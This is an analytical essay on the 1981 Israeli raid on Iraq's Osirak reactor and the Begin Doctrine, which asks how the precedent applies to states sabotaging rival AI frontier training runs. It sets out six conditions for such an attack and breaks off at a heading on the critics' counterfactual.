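# The Begin Doctrine as a precedent for attacking AI training runs

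## What is the Begin Doctrine, and what would it mean for an AI training run?

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-designed nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad, and destroyed it before it had ever run.

The Israeli government announced the raid the next day and declared that it would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction. This policy is called the Begin Doctrine, after Menachem Begin, the prime minister who ordered the raid. Later Israeli governments followed it when they attacked a reactor in Syria in 2007 and Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

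Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal, describes a similar idea for AI. States would deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects. The obvious target is a frontier training run, the computation that produces an AI model at least as capable as the best existing ones. The fear is that a rival's run might produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans across a wide variety of tasks, or superintelligence, which far exceeds them at nearly all cognitive tasks. By then, the argument goes, nobody could undo it, which is much like what Begin argued about the reactor.

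### What Begin said

The Israeli government first set out the doctrine in its statement of 8 June 1981. Yehuda Blum, Israel's ambassador to the United Nations, sent an English text, which survives as the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981). The government said it would under no circumstances "allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against our people" and would defend Israel's citizens "in time, and with all the means at our disposal".

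In much of the statement, the government argued that Israel had to attack before the reactor started up, which could be within weeks. It said that reliable sources had given it two dates for the start-up, the beginning of July and the beginning of September 1981. After that, it said, the reactor would be "hot", meaning that its core would hold intensely radioactive material, and bombing it would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad. The government said that no Israeli government could contemplate such an attack, so Israel would have had to let Iraq make its bombs.

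English versions of the statement differ, and so do quotations of the doctrine. *Israeli Planes Destroy Iraq Nuclear Reactor*, a Jewish Telegraphic Agency report from the same day, has the government refusing to let the enemy "produce such inhuman weapons". Another version begins "On no account shall we permit". The text that Israel sent to the UN uses "develop" rather than "produce", which matters a little because a ban on developing a weapon applies years earlier than a ban on producing one.

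On 9 June Begin defended the raid at a press conference. According to Time's report *Attack*, he said that the reactor would soon have let Iraq make three to five bombs of 20 kilotons each, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. He called the raid a "morally supreme act of national self-defense" and, speaking of a second Holocaust, said "Never again, never again." Asked what Israel would do if Libya got the bomb, he replied, to laughter, that Israel would deal with Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, first and with Libya's Muammar Gaddafi "another time".

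At that press conference, Begin offered proof of Iraq's intent that did not hold up. He read out a sentence that he attributed to the Baghdad newspaper *al-Thawra* of 4 October 1980, saying that Iranians need not fear the reactor because Iraq meant to use it against "the Zionist enemy". Library of Congress researchers checked this and seven similar quotations, and found no such sentence in *al-Thawra* (US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 1981). A different paper, *al-Jumhuriyah*, had said on the same day that the reactor was a grave danger for Israel, but it attributed that view to Begin and other Israelis. Begin's own government could not find the quotation either, and by 14 June, the Israeli newspaper *Davar* reported, the Foreign Ministry had told its representatives abroad to stop using it. None of this proves that Iraq's intentions were peaceful.

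Begin claimed to have set a precedent in a live interview on CBS's *Face the Nation*. Some later accounts date the interview to 15 June, but contemporary ones point to Sunday 14 June. In the UN Security Council's *Attack on Iraq* (1981), the record of a debate on 17 June, Guyana's delegate places a televised interview with Begin on "last Sunday" and complains that Begin had promised to destroy the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it, though not necessarily with planes. Begin also told CBS he had felt "absolutely sure" that Iraq planned to build a bomb, and the State Department repeated the next day that the US had no evidence Iraq was building one, according to JTA's *State Department Repeats U.S. Had No Evidence Iraq Was Building a Bomb*.

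Later writers quote Begin as saying in the interview that the attack "will be a precedent for every future government in Israel", and that every future prime minister would do the same in similar circumstances. The evidence from 1981 is weaker for these remarks. The blog Crooks and Liars (2010) reproduces a CBS News report in which the correspondent John Blackstone paraphrased Begin's prediction that the attack would set a precedent for future Israeli governments. The substance of the remarks therefore seems reliable, but the exact words come from later quotations.

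Begin might never have made his statement. In *The Begin Doctrine*, a 2018 assessment from the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, Amos Yadlin writes that Israel had decided in 1981 not to take responsibility for the raid. Begin did so anyway, apparently because an election was coming. Yadlin calls the doctrine "unofficial" and defines it more narrowly than Begin did, as holding that states hostile to Israel that call for its destruction must not develop a nuclear military capability. Begin's statement covered any enemy and all weapons of mass destruction.

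### Why the raid was preventive

In 1981, both critics and defenders of the raid often called it pre-emptive. Strategists use the term more strictly. A pre-emptive attack hits an enemy that the attacker believes is about to strike, while a preventive attack aims to stop a threat that may arise later. The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War in 1967. Time pointed out in its report on the raid in Iraq that the Security Council did not condemn the 1967 attack.

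The difference affects how other governments judge an attack, as Colonel Patrick Sullivan explains in a piece for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, drawing on the political scientist Scott Silverstone. No state has to wait for an imminent attack, so other states accept pre-emption as a last resort. A state that attacks years ahead had time to try something else, and other governments will hold that against it.

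By this test the 1981 raid was preventive, since Begin himself told the press conference that Iraq would have had its bombs in two to four years. Ireland's delegate, Noel Dorr, criticised the Israeli case in the Security Council on 15 June (UN Security Council, *Security Council Official Records, Thirty-Sixth Year, 2283rd Meeting*, 1981). In his account, Israel asserted that Iraq would secretly produce a bomb within three to five years and would use it whatever the consequences for Iraq and for the Arabs living nearby. Israel concluded from these two predictions that it could strike at once. Dorr objected that this amounted to self-defence against "all possible future dangers, subjectively assessed", though he still called the strike pre-emptive. At the Senate hearing Robert McFarlane of the State Department said that Israel had an alternative to force because diplomacy had not been exhausted.

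The urgency in June 1981 came from the reactor's approaching start-up date, after which Israel could not have bombed it without contaminating Baghdad with radioactive material. An Iraqi nuclear attack was still at least years away, and might never have come.

The best defence of acting early is that a state facing a nuclear threat may never get the chance for a proper pre-emptive attack. Sullivan, who is critical of the raid, concedes much of this. A state cannot wait until its opponent has tested a bomb, because a failed attack would then risk a nuclear reply. It could wait until the opponent is weeks or months from having enough material, but only with near-perfect intelligence, which it will rarely have. Caution therefore favours acting earlier, and a state that is cautious enough can end up justifying an attack on a peaceful programme. A later section covers whether the law allows any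 of this.

### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Each is made in a different kind of plant, and Begin's argument about timing applies to only one kind.

Plutonium comes from reactors, where atoms of uranium-235 split and release neutrons. Nearly all natural uranium is a heavier form, uranium-238, which turns into plutonium-239 within days of absorbing a neutron. Technicians then have to separate the plutonium chemically from the irradiated uranium, behind heavy shielding, in a step called reprocessing.

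Osirak was a research reactor, built to expose materials to neutrons. Warren Donnelly of the Library of Congress described it in a report that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed. At full power it would have released 70 megawatts of heat, against more than 3,000 for the reactor of a large power station. In normal use it could have made small quantities of plutonium, if Italy delivered the shielded laboratory for reprocessing and Iraq started operating it. To make as much as possible, Iraq would probably have had to modify the core and the cooling system and replace the reflectors around the core with uranium. The fuel could also have been a source of bomb material, because 93 percent of its uranium was uranium-235. Israel's statement of 8 June therefore mentioned both plutonium and enriched uranium.

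A state can enrich uranium for weapons without a reactor. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and rows of fast-spinning centrifuges can raise that share step by step, to a few percent for power stations or around 90 percent for weapons. Yadlin notes that a state can disperse, hide and protect centrifuges better than it can a reactor. Bombing a centrifuge hall would also not threaten a city with fallout on the scale Begin described, even after the hall had started running, so the start-up date does not set a deadline for an attack. The doctrine grew out of a single large building with such a deadline, and it is harder to apply to a programme without those features.

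### What a frontier training run is

An AI model of this kind is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training is the process of finding good values for them. Training takes place in a data centre, a building or group of buildings where a fast network links tens of thousands or more specialised chips, with enough power and cooling to run them.

The first large stage is pre-training. The model receives text with the next fragment hidden and guesses what comes next. The software compares the guess with the real text, nudges the weights so that the right answer becomes a little more likely, and does this again across trillions of fragments. The amount of calculation, or compute, is a count of basic arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is

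compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments.

Pre-training a hypothetical model with one trillion weights, all active for every fragment of text, on 20 trillion fragments would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 50,000 chips would need about 70 days. A run of this kind is a large industrial undertaking that lasts weeks or months, which makes the comparison with a reactor tempting.

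After pre-training, developers improve the model through post-training. They show it examples of good answers, or let it attempt tasks such as programming problems, score the attempts automatically and adjust the weights to favour whatever scored well. Much of a model's skill at long practical tasks comes from this stage, so its abilities are not fixed when pre-training ends. Running a model to produce output is called inference. It can use the same chips as training, and post-training requires a lot of it to generate the attempts.

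A training run produces a file of weights. One trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a drive the size of a paperback. Developers also save copies of the weights during training, in case something breaks. They could copy the weights to another building overnight, which nobody can do with a stock of plutonium.

### Two meanings of attribution

Discussions of sabotage easily confuse two kinds of attribution. Attribution of the programme means establishing which state or company owns and controls a reactor or training run, while attribution of the attack means establishing who damaged it.

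In 1981 it was easy to tell both whose programme had been attacked and who had attacked it. The reactor belonged to the Iraqi government, and Israel announced within a day that it had bombed it. After the 2007 strike on Syria, Israel kept silent, which in Yadlin's view spared Syria's ruler, Bashar al-Assad, from having to retaliate. An attacker may therefore want it to be clear who runs the programme but not who attacked it. An AI programme is itself hard to attribute, because a private company may train a model on rented chips in another country.

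### Six conditions

Begin never listed the conditions of his doctrine, so the six below are a reconstruction, based partly on the statement of 8 June and partly on the arguments against attacking that Yadlin says an Israeli leader has to weigh. They describe what has to be true for such an attack to achieve its aim.

1. The attacker can find the facility. Osirak was a known construction site, and international inspectors had visited it in January 1981. A large data centre may be just as visible, but an outsider also has to learn that a particular training run is going on inside. Detectability here covers both.
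2. The attacker can judge the facility's purpose and timing. Begin had two start-up dates and a claim about Iraqi intentions. A training run serves many purposes at once, and its developers may not know themselves what the model will be able to do.
3. The attacker can tie the programme to a hostile state. Begin spoke of "an enemy", and a company is not obviously one.
4. The attacker can destroy the facility before it becomes dangerous. For a reactor this means before it is hot.
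5. The loss costs the target significant time. Yadlin lists the objection that bombing a reactor only postpones a determined state's bomb by a few years, and may even speed up the effort.
6. The attacker can bear the response, whether that is war, sanctions or isolation. Iraq in 1981 had no common border with Israel and no missile that could reach it, and was fighting Iran. The United States and China, where the leading AI developers are, both have nuclear weapons.

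This list of six omits the requirement that peaceful means have failed. That requirement bears more on whether an attack is justified than on whether it would succeed, so it belongs with the legal question, though Yadlin counts the chance of a milder solution among the reasons to hold back. The following sections test each of the six against Iraq, Syria and Iran, and then against AI training.

The second and fourth conditions are hard to meet at the same time. Yadlin says that an attack on a reactor is feasible early on but has little legitimacy, and that by the time it has legitimacy it is no longer an option. A training run would pose the same dilemma for a different reason. Evidence that a model is dangerous is likely to be strongest once the model exists and someone can test it, and by then its owner may have copied the weights elsewhere. If so, bombing the data centre would not destroy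 the model, though it would destroy chips, which could hamper the owner's use of the model and delay the next one.

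## What did Israel know about Iraq's reactor when it attacked?

Israel knew where Osirak was. The London *Daily Mail* reported in January 1976 that Iraq might soon be able to make nuclear weapons with French help, and the reactor was built openly at Tuwaitha, a research centre about 17 kilometres southeast of Baghdad. People disagreed about what Iraq wanted the reactor for and how soon it could yield a bomb, with experts' estimates ranging from under eight months to thirty years.

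### The reactor and its fuel

In late 1974 Iraq asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which runs on natural uranium and makes plutonium efficiently. France had used this type for its own bombs, according to *Operation Opera*, an article in Israel Defense by Rafael Ofek, a former Israeli intelligence analyst. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), by the political scientist Dan Reiter, estimates that the reactor could have produced enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, and offered Iraq a copy of Osiris, a research reactor near Paris, along with a small training reactor called Isis. The two governments signed a cooperation agreement "for peaceful purposes" in November 1975. The French called the project Osirak, from Osiris and Iraq. The Iraqis called the large reactor Tammuz 1 and the small one Tammuz 2.

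Some sources give Osirak's thermal power as 40 megawatts and others as 70. The design could reach 70, but Reiter notes that the Iraqi reactor could only have run at 40 because it had a heavy-water moderator attached, which slows neutrons. Plutonium output is roughly proportional to power, so an analyst who assumed 70 megawatts could estimate 75 percent more plutonium than one who assumed 40.

France was to supply 72 kilograms of the highly enriched fuel in six shipments. The first shipment, about 12.5 kilograms, arrived in June 1980. By then France had developed a fuel called Caramel, enriched to only about 7 percent, and had tried to substitute it. Iraq refused, and since Caramel was not yet on the market, France kept to the original contract. According to Ofek, Israeli experts dismissed the offer as a smokescreen. They expected the reactor to reach Iraq with its original fuel before Caramel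 was ready, and thought Iraq could use the reactor to make plutonium with either fuel.

### What Israel could see

Israeli intelligence set up a working group called New Era, with members from the Mossad, military intelligence and the Israel Atomic Energy Commission. Ofek writes that by mid-1977 Israel had the project plan and images of the excavation. Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, compiled key words and then the contractors' telex numbers to pick their telegrams out of international traffic. It used much the same method for telephone calls between Baghdad and Paris.

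These methods produced detailed intelligence. In early 1980 Unit 8200 intercepted a telegram complaining that nobody could find a welding machine in the reactor building. Ofek says that the analysts could have replied with the room it was in. They also learned the thickness of the concrete walls and spotted the Iraqi transport plane that landed near the French nuclear centre at Cadarache to collect the fuel. Time reported in 1981 that Israel had blueprints of the entire reactor. Israel also had access to American satellite photographs. Bobby Ray Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, later said that he restricted that access after the raid.

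All of this information was about the building and its timetable, such as a contractor's telex on when a wall would be finished. Israel could not learn from it what Saddam Hussein would decide to do with the reactor years later.

### What Iraq wanted it for

The best-known evidence is a remark by Saddam, then vice-president. On 8 September 1975 he called the French deal "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon", and added that this was not its declared purpose. Reiter takes the remark from a book by the Israeli journalist Shlomo Nakdimon.

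Quotations in this dispute need some care. Peter Ford, an American fighter pilot, drew partly on interviews with Israeli policymakers for his study *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (2005). He too accepts the 1975 remark. He also repeats the sentence about "the Zionist enemy" that Library of Congress researchers had failed to find in *al-Thawra*, but attributes it to Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister.

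Iraq's purchases are better evidence of its intentions than its leaders' speeches. Ford, following Nakdimon, points out that Iraqi scientists had barely begun to use the research reactor the Soviet Union had already supplied. France could have sold Iraq a modern power reactor to generate electricity, but Iraq showed no interest. Iraq also turned down the fuel that was useless for bombs, and it bought from Italy a shielded laboratory of the kind needed to separate plutonium.

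American intelligence agencies had much the same facts as Israel but did not reach its conclusion. In a CIA memorandum from about 1979, *Iraq's Nuclear Interests, Programs and Options*, analysts from several agencies wrote that they had no hard evidence that Iraq had decided to acquire nuclear weapons. They believed Iraq had decided to put itself in a position to build them later, by creating a fairly self-sufficient nuclear industry. They called their judgements largely speculative. American diplomats were blunter in private, and in July 1979 told Italy of their "strong belief" that Iraq was pursuing a nuclear capability, according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (2021). Israel may have seen little difference between pursuing that capability and deciding to build a bomb, though the two are distinct.

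Iraqi scientists have since contradicted each other about when the weapons programme began. Khidhir Hamza wrote that Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to break Iraq's treaty commitments and build a weapon. Imad Khadduri says the programme began only after the Israeli attack. Reiter thinks Khadduri probably overstates this, but he also records that Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal called Hamza a "professional liar". Saddam probably wanted the option of a bomb, but it remains uncertain whether he had ordered one by 1981.

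### How long one bomb would have taken

To make plutonium in quantity, Iraq would have had to place natural or depleted uranium where the reactor's neutrons could reach it. Hans Gruemm, then head of safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), described the most productive way in *Safeguards and Tamuz*, his December 1981 defence of the inspections. Technicians would remove the reflectors from the core, put 15 to 20 elements of natural or depleted uranium among the fuel, and surround the core with a blanket of more such elements. Filling only the vacant positions in the core would have been simpler, but the uranium would have absorbed far fewer neutrons.

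The time needed to produce plutonium for one bomb is the amount the bomb requires divided by the amount made each year. Reiter gives 5 kilograms as the requirement for the most sophisticated designs, which Iraq may not have been able to build. At the Israeli estimate of 8 kilograms a year, Iraq would have needed 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625 years, or seven and a half months. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates Reiter collects.

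| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to 5 kg | Assumption about inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months | Output only; inspectors do not interfere |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months | Output only; inspectors do not interfere |
| Iraq (late 1979) | 2 kg | 2.5 years | Output only; inspectors do not interfere |
| CIA (1983) | 1 kg | 5 years | Output only; vacant core positions, constant full power |
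| Congressional Research Service (1981) | not given | 10 to 30 years | Iraq evades all inspections |

The US Congressional Research Service estimated how many years Iraq would need to produce enough plutonium for a bomb in the circumstances it thought most likely. If it also assumed that a bomb needs 5 kilograms, its range implies production of about 0.2 to 0.5 kilograms a year. None of these estimates includes the time needed to separate the plutonium or build the weapon. Using the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms for a bomb would raise the Israeli estimate to one year and the CIA's to eight.

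The gap between Israel's estimate and the CIA's probably comes mostly from the production method each assumed Iraq would use, not from a disagreement over physics. In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), the assessment that contains the 1-kilogram figure, CIA analysts also estimated that a blanket around the core could raise output to as much as 10 kilograms a year. Gruemm calculated 8 to 16 kilograms for the best arrangement, so Israel's figure of 8 was physically plausible. The CIA preferred the low figure because it strongly believed that Iraq could hardly build a blanket without the IAEA or the French noticing.

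Begin's public claim of three to five bombs fits the Israeli estimate. At 5 kilograms of plutonium each, the bombs would take two to three years to produce at the Israeli rate, and 15 to 25 years at the CIA's rate of 1 kilogram a year. Begin did not have the CIA's figure, which came two years after the raid, or the Congressional Research Service's estimate, which also came afterwards. But American analysts had already concluded in 1979 that a single bomb would require running the reactor around the clock for at least two years, and that Iraq could not do this in secret.

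The enriched fuel was a faster route to a bomb, because a bomb-maker could use it without starting the reactor. The same American analysts thought that if Iraq seized the first fuel loads for both reactors, it might have one bomb as early as 1981, though 1983 or 1984 was more likely. Gruemm replied that the fuel delivered by 1981 was not enough for a bomb. The IAEA's threshold for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms, about twice what Iraq had, and the contract reportedly allowed Iraq no more than 24 kilograms at a time.

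France had also taken secret precautions, such as irradiating the fuel beforehand, which makes it dangerous to handle. Nobody has established whether France told Israel about them, according to a text by the National Security Archive, a Washington research group, reprinted as Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021). If it did not, Israel attacked without knowing how hard the fuel would be to use.

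### Whether inspectors would have caught it

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting used to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. IAEA inspectors counted and measured the fuel when it arrived in June 1980. When they returned in January 1981, all of it was still there. Gruemm says the agency planned to visit every two weeks once France had delivered enough fuel for a bomb, and later to install tamper-proof cameras.

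French technicians would have watched far more closely than the IAEA. They were on site continuously and filed daily reports, and Iraq had agreed to let them inspect the site until 1989. Reiter cites a calculation that making plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods, each a metre long and weighing up to 20 kilograms, in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. Making the plutonium would also have used up fuel abnormally fast, and France supplied the fuel.

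Critics still found real weaknesses in the system. Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, complained in *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector* that Soviet and Hungarian nationals had carried out every inspection in Iraq since 1976, with advance notice and limited authority. Gruemm answered that Richter had never been to Iraq. Iraq did keep inspectors away for some months after an Iranian air raid in 1980, saying the building was unsafe, although some French technicians stayed and could reach the fuel.

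After the raid, Begin also made the weaker charge that there was a secret laboratory 40 metres below the reactor, a depth Israel later corrected to 4 metres. Gruemm identified the room as the vault for the control-rod machinery. He said it couldn't be used to make plutonium because a thick concrete slab and a steel plate shielded it from the reactor so that people could work there.

Gruemm quotes a better argument from the Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman. Ne'eman accepted that safeguards worked as long as a state respected them, but pointed out that a state could leave the treaty at three months' notice. Gruemm partly conceded the point. He wrote that detection deters nobody unless punishment follows, and wondered whether the Security Council would impose it.

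Even so, leaving the treaty would not have given Iraq a plutonium bomb quickly. At the Israeli rate, three months of production would have yielded 2 kilograms. France would presumably have stopped supplying fuel, and the CIA thought that running a blanket would take about six core loads a year. If six loads produced 10 kilograms of plutonium, 5 kilograms would have required three loads, one more than the contract allowed Iraq to hold. If Iraq had left the treaty, its stock of enriched fuel would have been a greater danger than plutonium production, especially after a second delivery.

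### The decision

Israel first tried to stop the project through diplomacy. Ford lists approaches to France, Italy, West Germany, Iran and the United States, starting in April 1975, when foreign minister Yigal Alon went to Paris before the contract was final. French ministers kept giving Israel the same assurances. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, said he had tried to intervene and failed. In September 1980 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, declined to press the French, saying their promises would have to be enough.

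Meanwhile, the project suffered a series of attacks that many people attribute to Israel. In April 1979, saboteurs blew up the reactor's core at La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon, days before France was to ship it. Time magazine estimated that this caused a two-year delay. In June 1980, Yahya al-Mashad, an Egyptian scientist with a senior post in the Iraqi programme, was murdered in his Paris hotel room. Two Iraqi engineers also died abroad in suspicious circumstances. Bombs went off at an Italian supplier that August, and technicians received death threats by letter. The National Security Archive's text states as fact that Israel carried out the 1979 sabotage and killed a leading scientist. Ford is more cautious, noting that the French authorities were not convinced that the Mossad had killed al-Mashad.

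Iran bombed the site first. On 30 September 1980, shortly after Iraq invaded Iran, two Iranian Phantom jets hit buildings at Tuwaitha but did little damage. Many foreign technicians left, and repairs began only in February 1981.

Israeli officials disagreed about how soon Iraq could build a bomb. Yehoshua Saguy, the head of military intelligence, wanted to keep looking for a solution without force because he thought Iraq would need five to ten years to produce the material. Begin acted on a worst case of one to two years. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Wars & Operations* gives the same two ranges, which roughly match the low and high estimates of plutonium production. At the CIA's later rate of 1 kilogram a year, Iraq would have needed five to eight years to make enough for a bomb, while at the Israeli rate it would have needed a year or less, plus some time to build the weapon. Begin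 chose the estimate under which waiting was most dangerous, as a cautious leader might, but that estimate was plausible only if Iraq fooled or expelled everyone watching the reactor.

The ministers who opposed the raid worried mainly that it would wreck the new peace with Egypt, alarm other Arab states and damage relations with France. Ezer Weizman, the defence minister, had ordered preparations for an air strike and then suspended them. He resigned in May 1980, and Begin took over his ministry, which in Ford's view reduced dissent in the cabinet. In October 1980 the cabinet approved the raid by ten votes to six.

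In June 1980 Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador to Israel, reported to Washington that there was "no more dangerous issue than this one", and that Israel would probably feel compelled to act well before Iraq had a weapon. His warnings apparently never reached the people who took office under Ronald Reagan in January 1981, and the raid surprised them.

### The deadline

Begin argued for attacking by June 1981 on the grounds that bombing a running reactor could spread fallout. The fuel's arrival did not set this deadline, since fresh uranium is only weakly radioactive and Iraq had been storing some at Tuwaitha for a year. Iranian planners reportedly avoided the reactor dome in 1980 because they feared it already held fuel.

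The reactor's start-up date was less certain than Begin made it sound. Ofek says Israeli military intelligence expected the reactor to become hot by July 1981, while the government's statement after the raid mentioned both July and September. The American analysts of 1979 had thought the planned completion in 1981 could easily slip by a year or more. Mahdi Obeidi, an Iraqi scientist, later wrote that the aluminium pipes leading to the reactor had flaws that would eventually have cost about $25 million to repair. The National Security Archive's text calls the start-up date disputed.

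Experts also disagreed about how dangerous it would have been to bomb Osirak once it was running. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who inspected the wreck in December 1982, rejected the claim that this would have spread deadly fallout over Baghdad. If he was right, Israel could have waited for better evidence and still destroyed the reactor. But Israel's leaders could not be sure of that, and Ofek recalls that they feared the political damage as well as the harm to local people. Begin also faced an election on 30 June, which his party won, and many people suspected that he had it in mind when he ordered the attack.

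### The raid

On Sunday 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s, escorted by six F-15s, flew low across Saudi Arabia to Tuwaitha, more than 1,600 kilometres from their bases. They arrived at 17:35 and wrecked the reactor in 80 seconds, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, and all the Israeli aircraft returned. Before dawn the command centre in Israel had a damage report based on what another French engineer had seen when he entered the building with a flashlight and found smashed concrete slabs in the water. Israeli military intelligence wanted to say that the planes were Iranian, but Begin overruled it. The bombs destroyed the reactor vessel and the control room, though the CIA later judged that many underground components had suffered little or no damage. The bombs also missed the enriched uranium. IAEA inspectors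 who entered the complex that November found all 12.5 kilograms, most of it in the pool of the small reactor next door.

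## Did the 1981 attack stop Iraq from pursuing a bomb?

Iraq never rebuilt Osirak, and defenders of the raid stress that the country never built a nuclear weapon either. Critics point to the huge weapons programme that United Nations inspectors found after the 1991 Gulf War, which Western intelligence had known nothing about. Which side is right depends on what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone.

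### The case that it worked

Israel claims that the raid set Iraq back by at least ten years, according to +972 Magazine's *The myth of the Osirak bombing and the march to Iran*. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the delay was as long as 15 years. Reiter cites that estimate and notes that Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary in 1991, later thanked the pilots personally for making "our job easier in Desert Storm", the American-led campaign that drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council, argued more cautiously that the raid only set the programme back, but by just enough to keep a bomb out of Saddam's hands during the wars of 1980–88 and 1991. He thought sanctions and inspections then stopped Saddam from getting one at all.

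These claims assume that, without the raid, Iraq would have made plutonium in Osirak through the 1980s and had a working bomb by early 1991. If it would still have had no bomb by then, the Gulf War and the inspections would have ended the programme anyway, and a ten-year delay would have made little difference.

Yadlin, who flew on the raid, relies less on what the reactor could do. In his INSS assessment he argues that the delay lasted far longer than any technical estimate would have predicted, because other events drew away Iraq's attention and money. The 2003 war then ruled out a revival for decades. This argument credits the raid with the effects of wars that Israel did not start. Yadlin could answer that delay is valuable because something else may happen in the meantime, but that helps him only if the raid caused a delay. He had earlier claimed that Iraq never fully resumed its programme,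 according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. That claim is hard to reconcile with what the inspectors found in 1991.

Reiter considers a 2004 article by Jeremy Tamsett the best-argued defence of the raid. Tamsett argued that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, and that enrichment then proved too hard. He thought that without the raid, Iraq could have spent the same money on secret reactors for making plutonium. He also assumed that Osirak could have produced 25 kilograms of plutonium a year. That is three times the Israeli estimate, and more than either Gruemm or the CIA calculated for the most productive arrangement.

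### What Iraq did after the raid

Before the raid, Saddam had jailed Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* that Jafar had complained about a colleague's arrest. Richard Wilson, the Harvard physicist who inspected the wreck, told the Institute for Public Accuracy that Saddam personally released Jafar in early July 1981. Reiter writes that Jafar was back at work in September, and he went on to run the programme. According to Jafar, Saddam told him that Iraq could not keep Israel at bay "without something to deter them with", and that the goal was now to build a weapon in secret.

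Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He argued that leaving would look like proof of Iraq's real intentions, so it was better to "stay inside and learn how to deceive them". IAEA inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work went on at sites they knew nothing about. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis how to disperse and disguise their plants, hide the heat they gave off, and build walls that would blow away in an explosion so that the rest of the structure could be repaired quickly.

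Iraq tried several ways of enriching uranium, mainly centrifuges and electromagnetic separation, in which magnets bend the paths of lighter and heavier uranium atoms by different amounts. It mined some uranium ore and bought more from Brazil, Portugal and Niger, and it got centrifuge technology from West Germany. In 1985, after France declined to rebuild Osirak, Iraq also began Project 182, a secret project to build a reactor for making plutonium. It planned to reuse pumps, heat exchangers and generators from the bombed reactor. Iraq seems to have given up on Project 182 in 1988, and the IAEA later found that the project had never got beyond theoretical studies.

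When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand. Jafar estimated that the thousand would have been ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb and the means to make 10 kilograms of enriched uranium a year. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, thought that centrifuges and magnets together would have yielded enough for two bombs by 1995, and 55 kilograms a year by 1997. He counted 55 kilograms as enough for three bombs, or about 18 kilograms each, so Jafar's 10 kilograms a year would have made one bomb roughly every two years.

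After the invasion Iraq also started a crash programme to build a bomb from reactor fuel it already had. This included about 12 kilograms of French fuel that the Israeli bombs had missed in 1981. Iraq also had some 14 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80 percent, which it planned to enrich to 93 percent with about 50 centrifuges. That would have yielded at most another 12 kilograms (14 × 0.80 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 12). The total of 24 kilograms would have been just under the IAEA's 25-kilogram threshold but above Albright's implied figure for one bomb. Some UN inspectors speculated that Iraq could have had a device by mid-1991. Reiter doubts it, because Iraq had not built the centrifuges or solved several bomb design problems.

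### How firm the figures are

The most quoted figures for the programme's growth are an increase from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Reiter takes them from Jafar's memoir and an interview Khidhir Hamza gave to CNN in February 2003, weeks before the American invasion.

Hamza is a poor witness. Hussein Kamal called him a liar and said that some of his documents were fake. Khadduri and Scott Ritter, a former weapons inspector, said that Hamza had done little work on weapons. Albright, who had once written an article with him, concluded that he had begun to exaggerate his experiences. Richard Perle and James Woolsey, both former American officials, defended him. Hamza's own claims are also in tension. He said that Iraq would have had one bomb by 1990 without the raid, but also that after the raid the programme was on course to make six a year.

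Other sources agree that the programme grew but disagree about how much. The quoted figures imply that the number of scientists rose 17-fold and the money 25-fold, while Sullivan of the Modern War Institute describes a tenfold increase in both. The journalist Bob Woodward, quoted in +972 Magazine, wrote that 5,000 people worked on the secret programme. Reiter does not say over how many years Iraq spent the $10 billion. Khadduri recalled "unlimited resources", but the National Security Archive's text in Shafaq News describes a government so strained by the war with Iran that little was left for nuclear research. The $10 billion total is therefore the weakest of these numbers, but the growth itself is much better established because inspectors saw the results.

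Jafar's centrifuge dates are a manager's forecast for machines that Iraq had not yet built, and such forecasts tend to be optimistic. The estimates by Jafar and Albright also cover only the material for a bomb, and making a weapon from it would have taken longer.

### What the critics think would have happened instead

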